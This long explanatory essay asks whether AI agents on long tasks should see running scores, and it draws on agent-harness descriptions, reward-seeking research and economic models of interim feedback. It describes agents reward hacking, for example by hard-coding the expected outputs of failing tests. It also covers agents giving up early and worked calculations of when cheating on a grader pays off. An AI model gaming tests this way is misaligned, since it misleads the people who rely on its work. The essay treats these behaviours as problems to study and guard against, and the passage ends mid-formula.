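# Should AI agents on long tasks see their own running score?

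## What a running score is and what can go wrong with it

A running score is any figure that shows a worker, partway through a task, how well the work is going. A salesperson who can see her total against a quota has one, and so does a marathon runner with a watch. AI agents can have them too. An agent is a language model that repeatedly takes actions with tools and reads the results until it stops or someone stops it. Agents now work for hours on a single task, and the people who use them have to decide whether to show them how many tests they have passed, the score they need to reach, their rank among rivals, or how much of their budget is left. This information can help an agent correct its mistakes, but it might also lead the agent to cheat, take reckless risks or give up early.

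### How an agent works through a long task

Suppose a company asks an agent to write a program that reads statements from a dozen banks and converts them into one spreadsheet format. The company has 40 automatic tests, each of which feeds the program a sample statement and compares the output with the correct spreadsheet. It will accept the program if at least 36 tests pass. It also limits the agent to 500,000 tokens, the small chunks of text in which language models read and write.

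A language model by itself only turns text into more text, so it cannot open a file or run a test. The software around it, called the harness, runs the model's actions and decides what the model sees. Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* gives the equation agent = model + harness.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the instructions, the list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message, which ends the loop, or a request for a tool call, such as a command that runs the tests. The harness executes any requested call, adds the output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This can happen hundreds of times.

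Codex resends the history at every step, so the prompt serves as the agent's working memory. A running score is a line of text that the harness puts into the prompt or leaves out. A model can only handle a limited number of tokens at once (its context window), so when the history of a long task grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. The shorter version could keep "31 of 40 passing" but lose the record of what the agent had already tried on the other nine.

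The score comes from a grader, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines as logic that scores some aspect of an agent's performance. The bank company can run its grader once, on the finished program, or let the agent use it throughout the task. A visible score is one the agent can see while working. A hidden evaluation checks the finished work on tests or data the agent never sees. The company could use both, showing the agent 40 tests and withholding another 40 bank statements.

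Leaving the score out of the prompt does not always hide it. If the test files are in the agent's folder, the agent can run them and count how many tests pass. Showing a score and giving access to the grader are therefore separate decisions, though in practice they often go together. An experimenter who removes both the displayed score and the test files can't tell from the outcome which of the two mattered.

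### Four kinds of information

Suppose the agent is partway through its task, has used 320,000 tokens, and has 31 tests passing. The harness could report four different things, each exactly or roughly.

| Kind of information | Exact version | Coarse version |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic feedback | Test 17 failed: expected 4 March, got 3 April | Some dates come out wrong |
| Total score against a pass mark | 31 of 40 pass, 36 needed | Below the pass mark |
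| Rank against rivals | Third of eight agents | In the top half |
| Countdown | 180,000 tokens left | More than a third of the budget left |

Diagnostic feedback is information about what is wrong with the work. The harness can send the message about test 17 and never mention a total. It can equally report 31 of 40 without naming a single failed test. A rank fixes neither: the agent could be third of eight with 39 passes or with 12. And a countdown, a display of the time, tokens, money or tool calls that remain, contains no news about quality at all. (Some products already show one, among them the service that Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes.)

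Keeping the four apart takes some care. An agent with a complete list of its nine failures can count them and work out its score, so a designer who wants to give diagnosis without a score has to report failures one at a time or in groups of unstated size. A score of 31 out of 40 gives the agent a measure of quality, but the agent also needs the pass mark of 36 to learn its interim standing, which is its position partway through the task relative to a pass mark or a rival.

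Timing can vary too. The harness might add the score after every tool call, once every 100,000 tokens, or only when the agent asks. A disclosure policy is a rule, set in advance, for what to tell the agent, when, and how precisely.

Real harnesses often deliver a verdict and a diagnosis together. In March 2026 Anthropic described a harness for building whole applications, in which a second agent grades each stage of the first agent's work on several criteria. If the work falls below the hard threshold for any criterion, the stage fails and the first agent gets a detailed account of what went wrong. The same harness could pass on the criticism without the verdict.

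### What the feedback is good for

Checks expose an agent's mistakes. In its guide to the coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic explains that without a check to run, an agent's only signal to stop is that the work "looks done". The user then has to find every error. With a test suite, the agent can run the tests, read the result and try again. In the bank example, the message about test 17 suggests that the program has read the day and month in the wrong order. The agent changes the order for that bank and reruns the tests. This fixes test 17 and perhaps two other failures.

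Most of this benefit comes from the diagnosis. A bare total helps a little. If an edit reduces the number of passes from 31 to 27, the agent has reason to undo it. A countdown of remaining tokens lets the agent save some for a final check. It is harder to see what an agent could fix after learning that it ranks third of eight, though the rank may indicate that a better solution exists.

Feedback can also come with a demand. The same guide describes a script that blocks the agent from ending its turn until a check passes, although Claude Code overrides the script after eight consecutive blocks. The agent gets both information and pressure, so if it behaves badly, the cause may be the pressure rather than the information.

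### Three things that can go wrong

Reward hacking is raising the score without achieving the purpose of the task. With nine tests still failing, the agent could copy the nine correct spreadsheets from the test files and make the program print the matching one whenever it receives one of those nine statements. The score would rise to 40 of 40, but the program would still garble new statements from the same banks. This is possible because passing tests is only a stand-in for working software. Rogero (2026) calls such stand-ins proxies in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

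Nobody had told the agent not to copy the answers, but NIST, the US standards agency, judges whether a test result is valid by whether the solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood. It can still be hard to tell a hack from ordinary programming. A rule for the odd way one bank writes negative amounts is ordinary programming, and a rule that recognises one particular test file is a hack, but a lot of code falls between the two. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, says in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that an outsider to a field may be unable to tell a clever optimisation from a hack.

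A desperate gamble is a risky action with a poor average result, which the agent takes because the safe course would miss the pass mark. Suppose 60,000 tokens remain and the agent still has 31 passes. If it goes on fixing one bug at a time, it will finish with about 33. It could instead throw away the part of the program that reads the files and write a new one. Say the rewrite has one chance in ten of reaching 38 passes, and nine chances in ten of leaving a half-finished program that passes 12. The average result of the rewrite is

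0.1 × 38 + 0.9 × 12 = 14.6 tests,

which is less than half of 33. But 33 misses the mark and 38 clears it, so an agent that aims only at the mark does better to rewrite. The company may well disagree, since it can probably find someone to finish a program that passes 33 tests, while one that passes 12 is close to useless. There is no cheating in this: if the rewrite comes off, the program really works. And "desperate" describes the bet. It implies nothing about what, if anything, the model feels.

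Giving up is stopping or cutting effort while the agent could still complete the task. This is very easy in the loop because a single message without a tool call ends the run. With 31 passes, nine failures and 180,000 tokens left, the agent might write that the remaining formats "need further work" and finish there. It could also keep working with less effort, tidying comments and leaving the failures alone. In the account of its application-building harness, Anthropic uses the term "context anxiety" for one form of giving up, in which some models begin to wrap up too early as they approach what they take to be the limit of their context window.

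But stopping is sometimes correct. If five separate pairs of tests require contradictory results, no program can pass more than 35 tests without cheating, and the agent should report that. An exit option lets the agent stop and report that the task cannot be done as specified. Without one, an agent faced with an impossible pass mark has fewer honest choices.

One line of feedback can help an agent either fix its program or cheat. "Expected 4 March, got 3 April" points to the bug, but it also contains the answer, so the agent could make the program print that date without fixing anything. A total score with a pass mark is less useful for either purpose. It does show how far the agent is from passing, and the agent can then conclude that it has to gamble to pass, or that it can't pass at all.

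### The score in training and the score at work

The worry that a model might chase a displayed score comes from how developers train it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For coding tasks, the score often comes from tests. As Rogero points out, the algorithm also reinforces cheating that succeeded.

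This training reward differs from a displayed score. The training algorithm uses the reward to change the model, which need not read it. A displayed score is text that the model reads, and it can affect only what the model writes during that run. When the bank company's agent moves from 31 passes to 40, its parameters don't change. METR makes the same point about evaluations, where the model receives no reward for its score. If it cheats there, the cheating is evidence of something it learned in training and carried over to tasks that look similar.

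During training, the score the model sees and the score that determines its reward can be the same. A developer may let the model run the tests as it works and then compute the reward from those same tests. Training would then reward the model thousands of times for checking how many tests pass and doing whatever raises that number, and the model might keep the habit afterwards.

How far this counts as a goal is debatable. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) treats reward-seeking as a matter of degree. A model is more reward-seeking the more it forms an internal picture of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what will score well there. The grader can be a reward model in training, an evaluation grader in testing, or a monitor once the model is in use. The paper also ties reward-seeking to particular kinds of input, so a model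 might reason about graders on agentic tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary chat. Showing the model a score such as "31 of 40" could well make a task resemble its training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* allows for a looser kind of reward-seeker that pursues "a heuristic sense of scoring well on the task", and acknowledges that how reward-seekers behave outside training is uncertain.

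Turner (2022) was more sceptical. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argued that reward builds habits into a model and should not be expected to become what the model primarily values. On that view, a coding agent may have learned "when a test fails, edit the code and run it again" without using any notion of reward. Højmark and colleagues allow for this possibility, since their definition excludes a model that earns high reward without representing its grader.

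This disagreement affects what we should expect a displayed score to do. If a model pursues scores as such, any credible score ought to affect its behaviour, even a kind it rarely saw in training, such as a rank. If it has only habits, the effect should depend on how closely the display resembles what it saw in training, so a test count might change its behaviour a good deal and a rank hardly at all.

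### Whether evidence about people carries over

Economists and psychologists have studied how people respond to learning where they stand for much longer than anyone has studied agents. There are two decent reasons to think some of their findings apply to agents. First, language models learn from human writing, which is full of people who cut corners when they fall behind or lose heart when they cannot win. A model may reproduce the pattern when its prompt describes the same situation. Second, the arithmetic of the gamble above is the same whoever is choosing, so a pass mark favours long shots for any person or agent that is behind and aims only to pass.

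Other parts of the human evidence depend on things that an agent may lack. People get tired and find effort unpleasant, so a discouraged worker benefits from slowing down, whereas the company pays for the tokens an agent uses. People also have money or reputation at stake. METR's human testers, for example, can earn more by scoring higher, while a model doing the same task earns nothing. People and models can also affect the score in different ways. A person can start the clock late, which the model cannot do, and a model with access to the scoring code may be able to rewrite it in seconds. Models also differ from one another because their training varies by developer and version. A finding about people that follows from the rules of the contest has a fair chance of holding for agents, but one that depends on fatigue, pride or pay needs separate evidence from agents before anyone relies on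 it.

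## Economic theory on telling people how they stand

Economists study disclosure with models in which each worker does whatever benefits her most, given the rules and what she knows. The models leave out pride and distress, so their predictions follow from the rules and the arithmetic. They do assume that the worker dislikes effort, and the predictions depend heavily on that. In the usual model, a firm can see how the work is going and the worker can't. The firm announces a disclosure policy at the start, and under that policy it may tell her partway through how the work is going.

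### One worker

Most AI agents work alone against a standard. *The Incentive Effects of Interim Performance Evaluations* (Lizzeri, Meyer and Persico, 2002) contains the closest model of this situation. A worker attempts a task twice. For each attempt, she chooses an effort level between 0 and 1, which is also her probability of success. The firm sees whether the first attempt succeeded and either tells her before the second or doesn't.

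Suppose a worker makes two attempts at a task, and an effort of e succeeds with probability e and costs her e²/2. The firm pays 0.2 for one success and 0.8 for two. If she hears nothing between attempts, her best effort is 1/3 each time, or 0.67 in total. If the firm tells her the first result, she puts in 0.6 after a success, because another would add 0.6 to her pay, and 0.2 after a failure, because a success would then add only 0.2. Feedback also makes a first success more valuable, because she can respond to it by working harder for the larger second reward. Her first effort therefore rises to 0.36, and her expected total effort to 0.70. Lizzeri and colleagues prove that, with quadratic costs, feedback raises total effort whenever the second success adds a different amount to her pay than the first.

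Feedback also raises the firm's expected wage bill in the example from 0.18 to 0.23, which is 28% more pay for 6% more effort. The best pay scheme may also depend on whether the firm gives feedback. A firm that gives none does best to pay only for two successes, which amounts to a pass mark. This works because a worker who doesn't know how her first attempt went has a reason to keep trying, since it may have succeeded. If she learns that it failed, she has no reason to continue.

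A second example shows how much feedback can hurt the firm. Suppose effort e costs the worker e³/3, and the firm pays 0.35 for two successes and nothing otherwise. Without feedback, the worker puts in 0.35 each time. With feedback, she stops after a failure and puts in 0.59 after a success. Her expected total effort falls from 0.70 to 0.59, while her expected pay rises from 0.043 to 0.077. A firm that gives feedback should therefore pay something for a single success too. Lizzeri and colleagues find that when the firm uses the best pay scheme for each case, any given amount of total effort costs it less without feedback.

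Someone who runs an AI agent usually can't change its incentives, because the developer set them in training. Lizzeri and colleagues mention a manager in a similar position, who has no control over pay and is judged only on output. In the quadratic case, that manager would choose to give feedback. But if the agent's incentives resemble a pass mark, with full credit for 36 tests and none for 33, the second example may be the better guide.

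Lizzeri and colleagues also consider a firm that learns something about the worker's ability, meaning how valuable her effort is. They advise the firm to tell her. If there is an even chance that her effort is worthless, telling her when it is spares both her and the firm a second attempt. They advise the firm to hide the outcome of the first attempt.

In a later model, from *Feedback Design in Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo, 2025), the firm has a reason to hide success. It sees only an all-or-nothing signal of effort and wants the worker to continue even after the signal arrives. Its best policy is to say nothing until a fixed date. From then on, it tells her as soon as she succeeds, and she may stop. Silence gets more work out of her, but the firm must pay more for each unit of work because she may already have succeeded. Ely and colleagues find the silent phase worthwhile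 only if the worker's cost of effort is less than half its value to the firm. These results assume that work after success has value. A company would want an agent to stop once its program passes the visible tests, unless passing them is poor evidence that the program works.

In these models the firm can pay as much as it likes. *Midterm Review* (Cetemen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds a cap on pay. The firm should judge the work only at the end if the cap is high, but if it is low, a midterm review can be worthwhile and can even induce effort that no permitted final payment would. The firm uses the rest of the job as a reward or a threat. The best policy sorts workers into at most four groups: those dismissed without pay, those who continue under a hard standard, those who continue under an easier one, and a few exceptional performers who get full pay at once and no more work. An AI agent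 earns no pay, so a model with capped pay may fit it better than one with unlimited pay. But the benefit in this model comes from what the firm does with the score, so it supports checkpoints that have consequences, not merely showing the agent its score.

### Two workers and one prize

With two workers, the firm can tell each how she compares with the other. *Information Feedback in a Dynamic Tournament* (Aoyagi, 2010) models two identical workers competing for a promotion over two stages. Each worker's score in a stage is her effort plus luck, and the higher total wins. After the first stage, the firm knows who leads and by how much.

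In the second stage, a little more effort is worth making only if it might change the winner. This is fairly likely in a close contest and unlikely in a lopsided one, and it is equally likely for the leader and the laggard. So the two choose the same effort, even though one of them is ahead. Write x for the lead, φ(x) for the gain from a little more effort at that lead, and c′(a) for the marginal cost of effort, meaning the cost of a little more when the worker is already putting in a. With full feedback each worker chooses a so that

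c′(a) = φ(x).

Without feedback she has to go by the average over all the leads there might be, so she chooses a so that

c′(a) = the average of φ(x).

The average marginal cost is therefore the same under both policies. Average effort can still differ, because when a curve bends, the average of its values differs from its value at the average (Jensen's inequality). Suppose close and lopsided contests are equally likely, and the gain φ is 0.36 in a close contest and 0.04 in a lopsided one, for an average of 0.20. The table gives the resulting effort for three shapes of marginal cost.

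| Marginal cost | Effort when told "close" | Effort when told "lopsided" | Average with feedback | Effort without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² (convex) | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.447 |
| a (a straight line) | 0.360 | 0.040 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| √a (concave) | 0.130 | 0.002 | 0.066 | 0.040 |

If the marginal cost of effort is convex, as in the first row, extra effort gets harder at an increasing rate, so good news about the contest raises effort by less than bad news lowers it. Aoyagi proves that giving no feedback then beats every other policy, including partial disclosure. If marginal cost is concave, full feedback beats every other policy, and if it is linear, the policy makes no difference.

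Workers put in the same first-stage effort whether or not they expect an announcement. If expecting one encouraged a worker, it would discourage her rival equally, but the two workers are identical, so it does neither. In the model of Lizzeri and colleagues, the worker has no rival, and feedback can raise early effort.

This result is hard to apply. Aoyagi points out that economists have no general agreement about the curvature it depends on, and the best policy under one shape is the worst under the other. For an AI agent, it isn't even clear what the cost of effort would be.

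The model also assumes that the firm keeps to its policy. If the firm could choose its announcement after seeing the scores, it would always announce whatever produced the most effort, and the workers would learn to ignore its announcements. A harness can follow a fixed rule regardless of the scores, but the agent would still have to know the rule and believe that the harness follows it.

*Feedback and Motivation in Dynamic Tournaments* (Ederer, 2010) models workers who can learn about their own ability from the score, which Aoyagi's workers cannot. They differ in ability, do not know their own, and get more out of each unit of effort if they are able. When feedback reveals a large lead, both workers reduce their effort because the contest is lopsided, which Ederer calls the evaluation effect. There is also a motivation effect, in which the leader concludes that she is probably able and that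 her effort is productive, while the laggard concludes the opposite. Before the review, each worker has an incentive to impress, because a good early score would make her rival doubt herself and ease off. Both work harder early on as a result, even though neither is fooled.

Which effect is larger depends on how luck is distributed. If the distribution is uniform, the evaluation effect disappears. If effort costs are also quadratic, feedback raises early effort and leaves average later effort unchanged but shifts it towards the more able worker, so output rises. If luck follows a bell curve, feedback can raise or lower output. In Ederer's numerical examples, full feedback increased total output when the variance of ability was 1 and reduced it when the variance was 0.5.

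The motivation effect occurs only if the worker learns something about herself from her score. Eight copies of the same AI model have the same ability, so a low rank among them is largely due to luck, and a rational copy would learn little from it except that it is behind. A rank would be more informative among different models.

Ederer's practical lesson is that an organisation would like to tell workers a lot about how to improve and little about their chances of winning, though he grants that the two are hard to separate in practice. This resembles the distinction between diagnostic feedback and interim standing. His model supports the lesson only in part, because "how to improve" in the model means knowing one's ability well enough to choose the right effort, and workers receive no feedback on specific faults in their work.

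A firm can also disclose selectively. In *Interim Performance Feedback in Multistage Tournaments* (Goltsman and Mukherjee, 2011), each worker either succeeds or fails at each stage, and the best policy is to make an announcement only if everyone has done poorly. Workers who hear it know that they are level and that the prize is still open. If the firm stays silent, someone has succeeded, but a worker who is behind can't be sure of being behind. The firm can't just pick the policy that gets the most effort in the final stage, because that policy may weaken the incentive to do well earlier. *Optimal Feedback in Contests* (Ely, Georgiadis and colleagues) arrives at a similar announcement, in a model where contestants always know about their own successes. At the end of each fixed cycle, the organiser divides the prize equally among those who have succeeded. If nobody has, the organiser tells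 everyone so and the contest starts again.

*When to Release Feedback in a Dynamic Tournament* treats time as continuous and finds that the timing of a progress report can change the size of its effect on total effort, but not whether that effect is positive or negative. The effect is largest when the report comes at some point after halfway. Timing matters more in the single-worker model of Cetemen and colleagues, where a very early review does harm because the score is still mostly noise, and a late one leaves little remaining work to use as a reward.

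### When the task may be impossible

In the models so far, everyone knows that the task can be done. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) studies contests for an innovation that may not be feasible. A worker who fails becomes more pessimistic about whether it can be done, and even more so if she hears that her rival failed too. The organiser needs only one success and wants both workers to keep trying until then.

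Their simplest example has two workers, two periods and a prize of 100. The innovation is feasible with probability one half, and each attempt at a feasible innovation succeeds with probability one half. If a worker fails in the first period and the organiser announces that her rival failed too, the probability that the innovation is feasible drops from 0.5 to 0.2, and her chance of success in the second period is 0.1. If she succeeds, the prize is worth 75 to her on average, because her rival may succeed at the same time and take half. Another attempt is therefore worth 7.5 to her, and she gives up if it costs 9.

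The organiser could hide the rival's result from the worker. If the whole prize goes to whoever succeeds first, this discourages her. She can win only if her rival failed, so the possibility that the rival succeeded lowers the value of her attempt to 6.25. Hiding the result works better if the organiser also divides the prize equally among all who succeed by the end. Then, if the rival did succeed, the innovation is certainly feasible and half the prize is still available. This raises the value of her attempt to 10.4, which is enough for her to make it.

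| | Whole prize to the first success | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Results announced | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Results hidden | 6.25 | 10.4 |

Hiding results therefore helps only when the prize is shared. Halac and colleagues point out that it would never help if everyone knew the innovation was feasible, because it helps only by withholding bad news about feasibility. In their more general model, the organiser does best to say nothing until a critical number of workers have succeeded, and then announce it.

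This seems to contradict Goltsman and Mukherjee, whose firm discloses results only when everyone has failed, but the difference depends on whether the task is known to be possible. If it is, news that everyone failed tells a worker that she can still win, but if the task may be impossible, the same news is a reason to stop. In *Designing Dynamic Contests*, Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir find that news of the competition in a race to complete an innovation reduces uncertainty about the project, but can also reduce the effort of those who are behind.

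A lone worker can also lose faith in a task. *Motivating Effort with Information about Future Rewards* (2021) models a manager who knows how promising a task is and decides what to tell the worker and when. Releasing the information gradually helps the manager only if the worker would grow pessimistic without news and the manager is less patient than the worker.

These are models of how to keep people working, which is the wrong aim for an AI agent whose tests contradict one another. Hiding the signs that the task is impossible would only waste the company's tokens and delay the agent's honest report.

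### How a lead makes both sides stop

The discouragement effect is the tendency of competitors to try less hard when one of them has a lead. *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (Goel, Yan and Zeidel, 2025) uses a simple model in which two players bid in two stages for a prize worth 1. The bids represent effort, so neither player gets their bid back, win or lose. The player with the higher total wins, and luck decides only ties.

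Suppose the first-stage bids are 0.4 and 0.1, and both players see them. The prize is worth 1, so the laggard will never add more than 1, and her total can't exceed 1.1. The leader can therefore guarantee a win by adding 0.7, for a gain of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If she stops, adding nothing, she wins only if the laggard also stops, so her two options are equally good when the laggard stops with probability 0.3. The laggard gains nothing further by stopping. If she adds just over 0.3, she overtakes the leader's 0.4 and wins if the leader has stopped, so she breaks even when the leader stops with probability 0.3. In equilibrium, each player stops with probability 0.3, which equals the size of the lead. A player who doesn't stop brings her total to a random point between 0.4 and 1.1.

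On average the leader adds 0.245 and the laggard 0.455. Level players would have added 0.5 each, so the lead has cut total second-stage effort from 1 to 0.7. The leader cuts back more than the laggard because she can sometimes win without doing anything further. The laggard can expect no net gain from carrying on, so stopping is not a mistake for him.

One might conclude that an organiser who wants effort should hide the lead. Yet Goel and colleagues prove that the disclosure policy makes no difference to expected total effort. Two players who foresee all this won't bid 0.4 and 0.1 to begin with, because both then lose 0.1 on average and either could have done better by never bidding. In equilibrium at least one of them bids nothing in the first stage. If the other bids h, that bid is also the lead, and the second-stage bids add up on average to

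½(1 − h)² + ½(1 − h²) = 1 − h.

Adding the h from the first stage gives 1, the value of the prize, whatever h is. Discouragement removes exactly as much effort as the leader spent to create it. The policy determines which opening bids are worth making, and so when the effort comes, but expected total effort stays the same. The theorem covers silence, full disclosure and cutoffs such as "your rival bid at least 0.5", and Goel and colleagues extend it to announcements of rank. (In their laboratory experiment people bid too much, but total bids did not differ detectably between policies.)

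The theorem depends on players who know the policy in advance and plan for it. An agent that unexpectedly learns halfway through that it ranks last could not have planned for this, so the news might discourage it without having made it work harder earlier. The effect also requires that players lose something by exerting effort, and an agent that doesn't pay for its own tokens loses nothing. If such an agent slows down after seeing a low rank, it is more likely because of something it learned in training than because it weighed the effort against the reward.

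### What the models leave out

Aoyagi, Ederer, and Goel and colleagues keep the prize and the rules fixed and vary only what the players learn, so their comparisons isolate the effect of disclosure. Lizzeri and colleagues do the same in their first comparison, which keeps pay fixed, but their second changes the pay scheme along with the feedback. The most striking result of Halac and colleagues also requires changing how the organiser divides the prize.

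Most of these models are about how to get as much effort as possible, or a given amount as cheaply as possible. More effort is a doubtful aim for a company that pays for every token and wants a program that works. The models also leave out the main benefit of feedback to an agent, which is that it can reveal mistakes. A worker in these models may change how hard she works when she learns her score, but she doesn't discover that she has read the day and month in the wrong order. Lizzeri and colleagues accept that feedback is valuable where it helps people do their jobs better, but set that benefit aside to study incentives.

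The workers in most of these models also cannot choose a riskier method or fake their output, so a better score comes only from effort or luck. *Are Interim Performance Evaluations Optimal when the Evaluations are Subject to Manipulation?* (Jiang, 2021) is an exception, since its model lets a manager manipulate the reports on which the firm judges him. Interim evaluation makes it easier to motivate him early on and spreads his risk, but it also raises the expected cost of manipulation later, and the firm has to pay him more to compensate. Jiang concludes that interim evaluation is worthwhile if the manager dislikes risk enough. That condition is difficult to apply to an AI agent, which has no income to lose and may be able to rewrite its grader with almost no effort.

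## When a visible score makes gambling or cheating pay

Most of the models above let workers change only how hard they work. An agent can also take a long shot or fake the result, and seeing its score can change when either is worthwhile. The three calculations below use invented numbers for illustration. The ones about gambling and cheating assume that the agent cares only about whether it passes, not about the margin by which it passes or fails. The one about overfitting assumes only that the agent trusts the score it sees.

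### A long shot when behind

Suppose an agent has one step left and is either 2 points above the pass mark or 2 points below it, with equal probability. It can take a safe step, such as tidying its code, which leaves the quality of the work unchanged. Or it can gamble on a last-minute rewrite, which adds 3 points with probability 0.3 and otherwise takes 3 away. On average the gamble changes quality by

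0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.2 points.

If the harness hides the agent's standing, the agent plays safe. With the safe step, it passes whenever it was ahead, which is half the time. If it gambled, it would pass only 30% of the time, because a failed gamble leaves it 1 point short even if it was ahead.

If the harness shows the standing, an agent that is ahead plays safe and is certain to pass. An agent that is behind will certainly fail if it plays safe, so it gambles. The pass rate is

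0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65.

| | What the agent does | Pass rate | Average change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing hidden | Always plays safe | 50% | 0 |
| Standing shown | Gambles when behind | 65% | −0.6 points |

With the display, the work is worse on average, and the failures are 5 points below the pass mark instead of 2. A company that looked only at the pass rate would conclude that the display had helped.

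The display can lower quality even when the gamble raises the score on average. Suppose the rewrite succeeds with probability 0.6, so that it adds 0.6 points on average. An agent that can't see its score always gambles, because doing so raises its chance of passing from 50% to 60%. An agent that sees it is ahead refuses, because it gains nothing from a higher score. The display therefore raises the pass rate from 60% to 80% but cuts the average improvement from 0.6 points to 0.3.

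Hiding the standing doesn't always prevent gambling. In the earlier example of the bad gamble, suppose the agent knows that the task is hard and that it has an 80% chance of being behind. If it can't see its standing, it would pass 20% of the time by playing safe and 30% by gambling, so it always gambles, even when it is ahead. If it can see its standing, it gambles only when behind, which raises the pass rate to 44% and reduces the average loss of quality from 1.2 points to 0.96. With these numbers, hiding the standing prevents gambling only if the agent thinks its chance of being behind is below 70%.

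The result also depends on what the agent values. If it valued each point of quality at more than a quarter of a pass, it would turn down the bad gamble even when behind, because the expected loss of 1.2 points would outweigh a 30% chance of passing.

Contests can encourage gambling even without a visible score. *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002) models a tournament in which contestants choose both how hard to work and how much risk to take. In the only equilibrium, they take too much risk and make little effort. When luck matters more, extra effort is less likely to change who wins. Hvide's remedy is to give the top prize to whoever produces the most moderate result, which can sustain low risk and high effort. That remedy would be of little use to a company that runs eight agents on the same job and keeps the best program. But if its agents gamble, the cause may be how it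 picks a winner rather than the rank it shows them.

People usually play safe when they are ahead in a competition and take risks when they are behind, but *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards* (Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin, 2024) cites a study of fund managers that found the reverse.

Language models may not fit this calculation. It requires an agent that responds to the odds, but in a betting task with stated odds, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that people raised their bets as the odds improved, while models bet much the same amount throughout. The calculation also requires stable preferences. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) tested whether models' choices between lotteries fit prospect theory, a standard account of how people weigh gains and losses. Larger models fitted it better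 and were mostly averse to risk, but some models' choices may have been too inconsistent to reflect stable preferences about risk.

Two experiments tested models that were short of money or chasing a target, and their results point in opposite directions. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six frontier models play poker. When they gave one player fewer chips and left the rest of the table unchanged, most models became more cautious. The experiment changed how many chips the model had, not whether it could see them. The game also set no particular total for a model to reach.

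*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested six smaller, older models on a gambling game. In each round, a model could stop or choose among three gambles that all lost money on average. When the prompt asked the model to set its own profit goal, the bankruptcy rate rose from about 19% to 36%. The models also chose the most variable gamble more often, even though it had the same expected loss as the least variable one. That looks like the behavior of the agent in the calculation, but an agent that cared only about passing would stop once it had passed, and the models raised their targets during play in almost half of these games. The experiment supports the idea that targets encourage risk, but it didn't vary the score display, so it doesn't show that a visible score has the same effect.

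### Cheating when honest work is likely to fail

Now suppose the agent can cheat. Honest work passes with probability 0.9 if the agent is ahead and 0.1 if it is behind, and the agent is equally likely to be ahead or behind. Cheating always passes but carries a penalty c, where a pass is worth 1. The penalty represents anything that counts against cheating, such as a reluctance learned in training or the risk of detection. If the only deterrent is that a detected cheat loses its pass, c is the probability of detection.

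An agent that doesn't know its standing expects honest work to pass half the time, so it cheats if 1 − c is more than 0.5, which means c is below 0.5. An agent that knows it is ahead cheats only if c is below 0.1, while one that knows it is behind cheats if c is below 0.9.

| Cost of cheating | Standing hidden | Standing shown |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Always cheats | Always cheats |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | Always cheats | Cheats when behind, half the time |
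| 0.5 to 0.9 | Never cheats | Cheats when behind, half the time |
| Above 0.9 | Never cheats | Never cheats |

Whether showing the score increases cheating therefore depends on how large the downside of cheating is for the agent. When the downside is fairly small, an agent that can't see its score cheats in case it is behind, and learning that it is ahead gives it a reason to stay honest. When the downside is fairly large, such an agent works honestly and accepts the risk of falling short, and learning that it is behind gives it a reason to cheat.

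The pass rate is a poor guide to which of these is happening, because it can rise while honest passes fall, or fall while they rise. If c is 0.7, showing the agent its standing raises the pass rate from 50% to 95%, but honest passes fall from 50% to 45% of all tasks. If c is 0.3, the pass rate falls from 100% to 95%, while honest passes rise from 0% to 45%. The company would need a hidden evaluation to tell which is happening. If that evaluation caught more than 90% of cheats and cancelled their passes, the agent would not cheat under either policy.

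When cheating is cheap, a vague message can work better than either silence or the truth. Take c = 0.3, so that the agent stays honest if it thinks honest work has at least a 70% chance of passing. The harness reports "on course" whenever the agent is ahead, and also in a third of the cases where it is behind. An agent that reads "on course" is then ahead with probability 0.75, and honest work passes with probability

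0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

which is just enough. The agent cheats only when the harness reports that it is behind, a third of the time instead of half. As in Aoyagi's tournament, the agent has to know the rule and believe that the harness follows it. The company also has to be comfortable sending "on course" to some agents that are behind.

In Jiang's model, interim evaluation makes later manipulation more costly to the firm because the manager can adapt his behaviour to the interim result. The calculation above shows that this can also help, since a good interim result can keep an agent honest.

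An agent may not make this calculation. If Turner is right that training mostly builds habits, a coding agent might cheat whenever a task resembles one where cheating earned reward, even if it has a good chance of succeeding honestly. Another model might refuse to cheat however much it would gain. The calculation also assumes that c stays the same when the harness shows the agent its standing, but c would fall if the harness also gave the agent access to the tests.

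### Overfitting without trying to cheat

An agent can also end up with a misleading score without deciding to cheat. Suppose an agent has to answer 1,000 yes/no questions. It can't see the correct answers, but each time it submits a full list, it learns what percentage it got right. It knows nothing about the subject, so it submits 400 lists of random guesses. If a list scores below 50%, the agent inverts every answer in it, which turns 49% into 51%. It then takes the majority answer to each question across the 400 lists.

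A random list typically misses 500 correct answers by about 12.6 in one direction or the other, so after the inversions the average list is right 51.26% of the time. That is a tiny edge, but the vote combines 400 of them. On any one question, an average of about 205 lists have the right answer, with a standard deviation of 10, and the majority is right if the number exceeds 200. In general, with k lists and n questions, the majority vote scores about

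Φ(√(2k / πn)),

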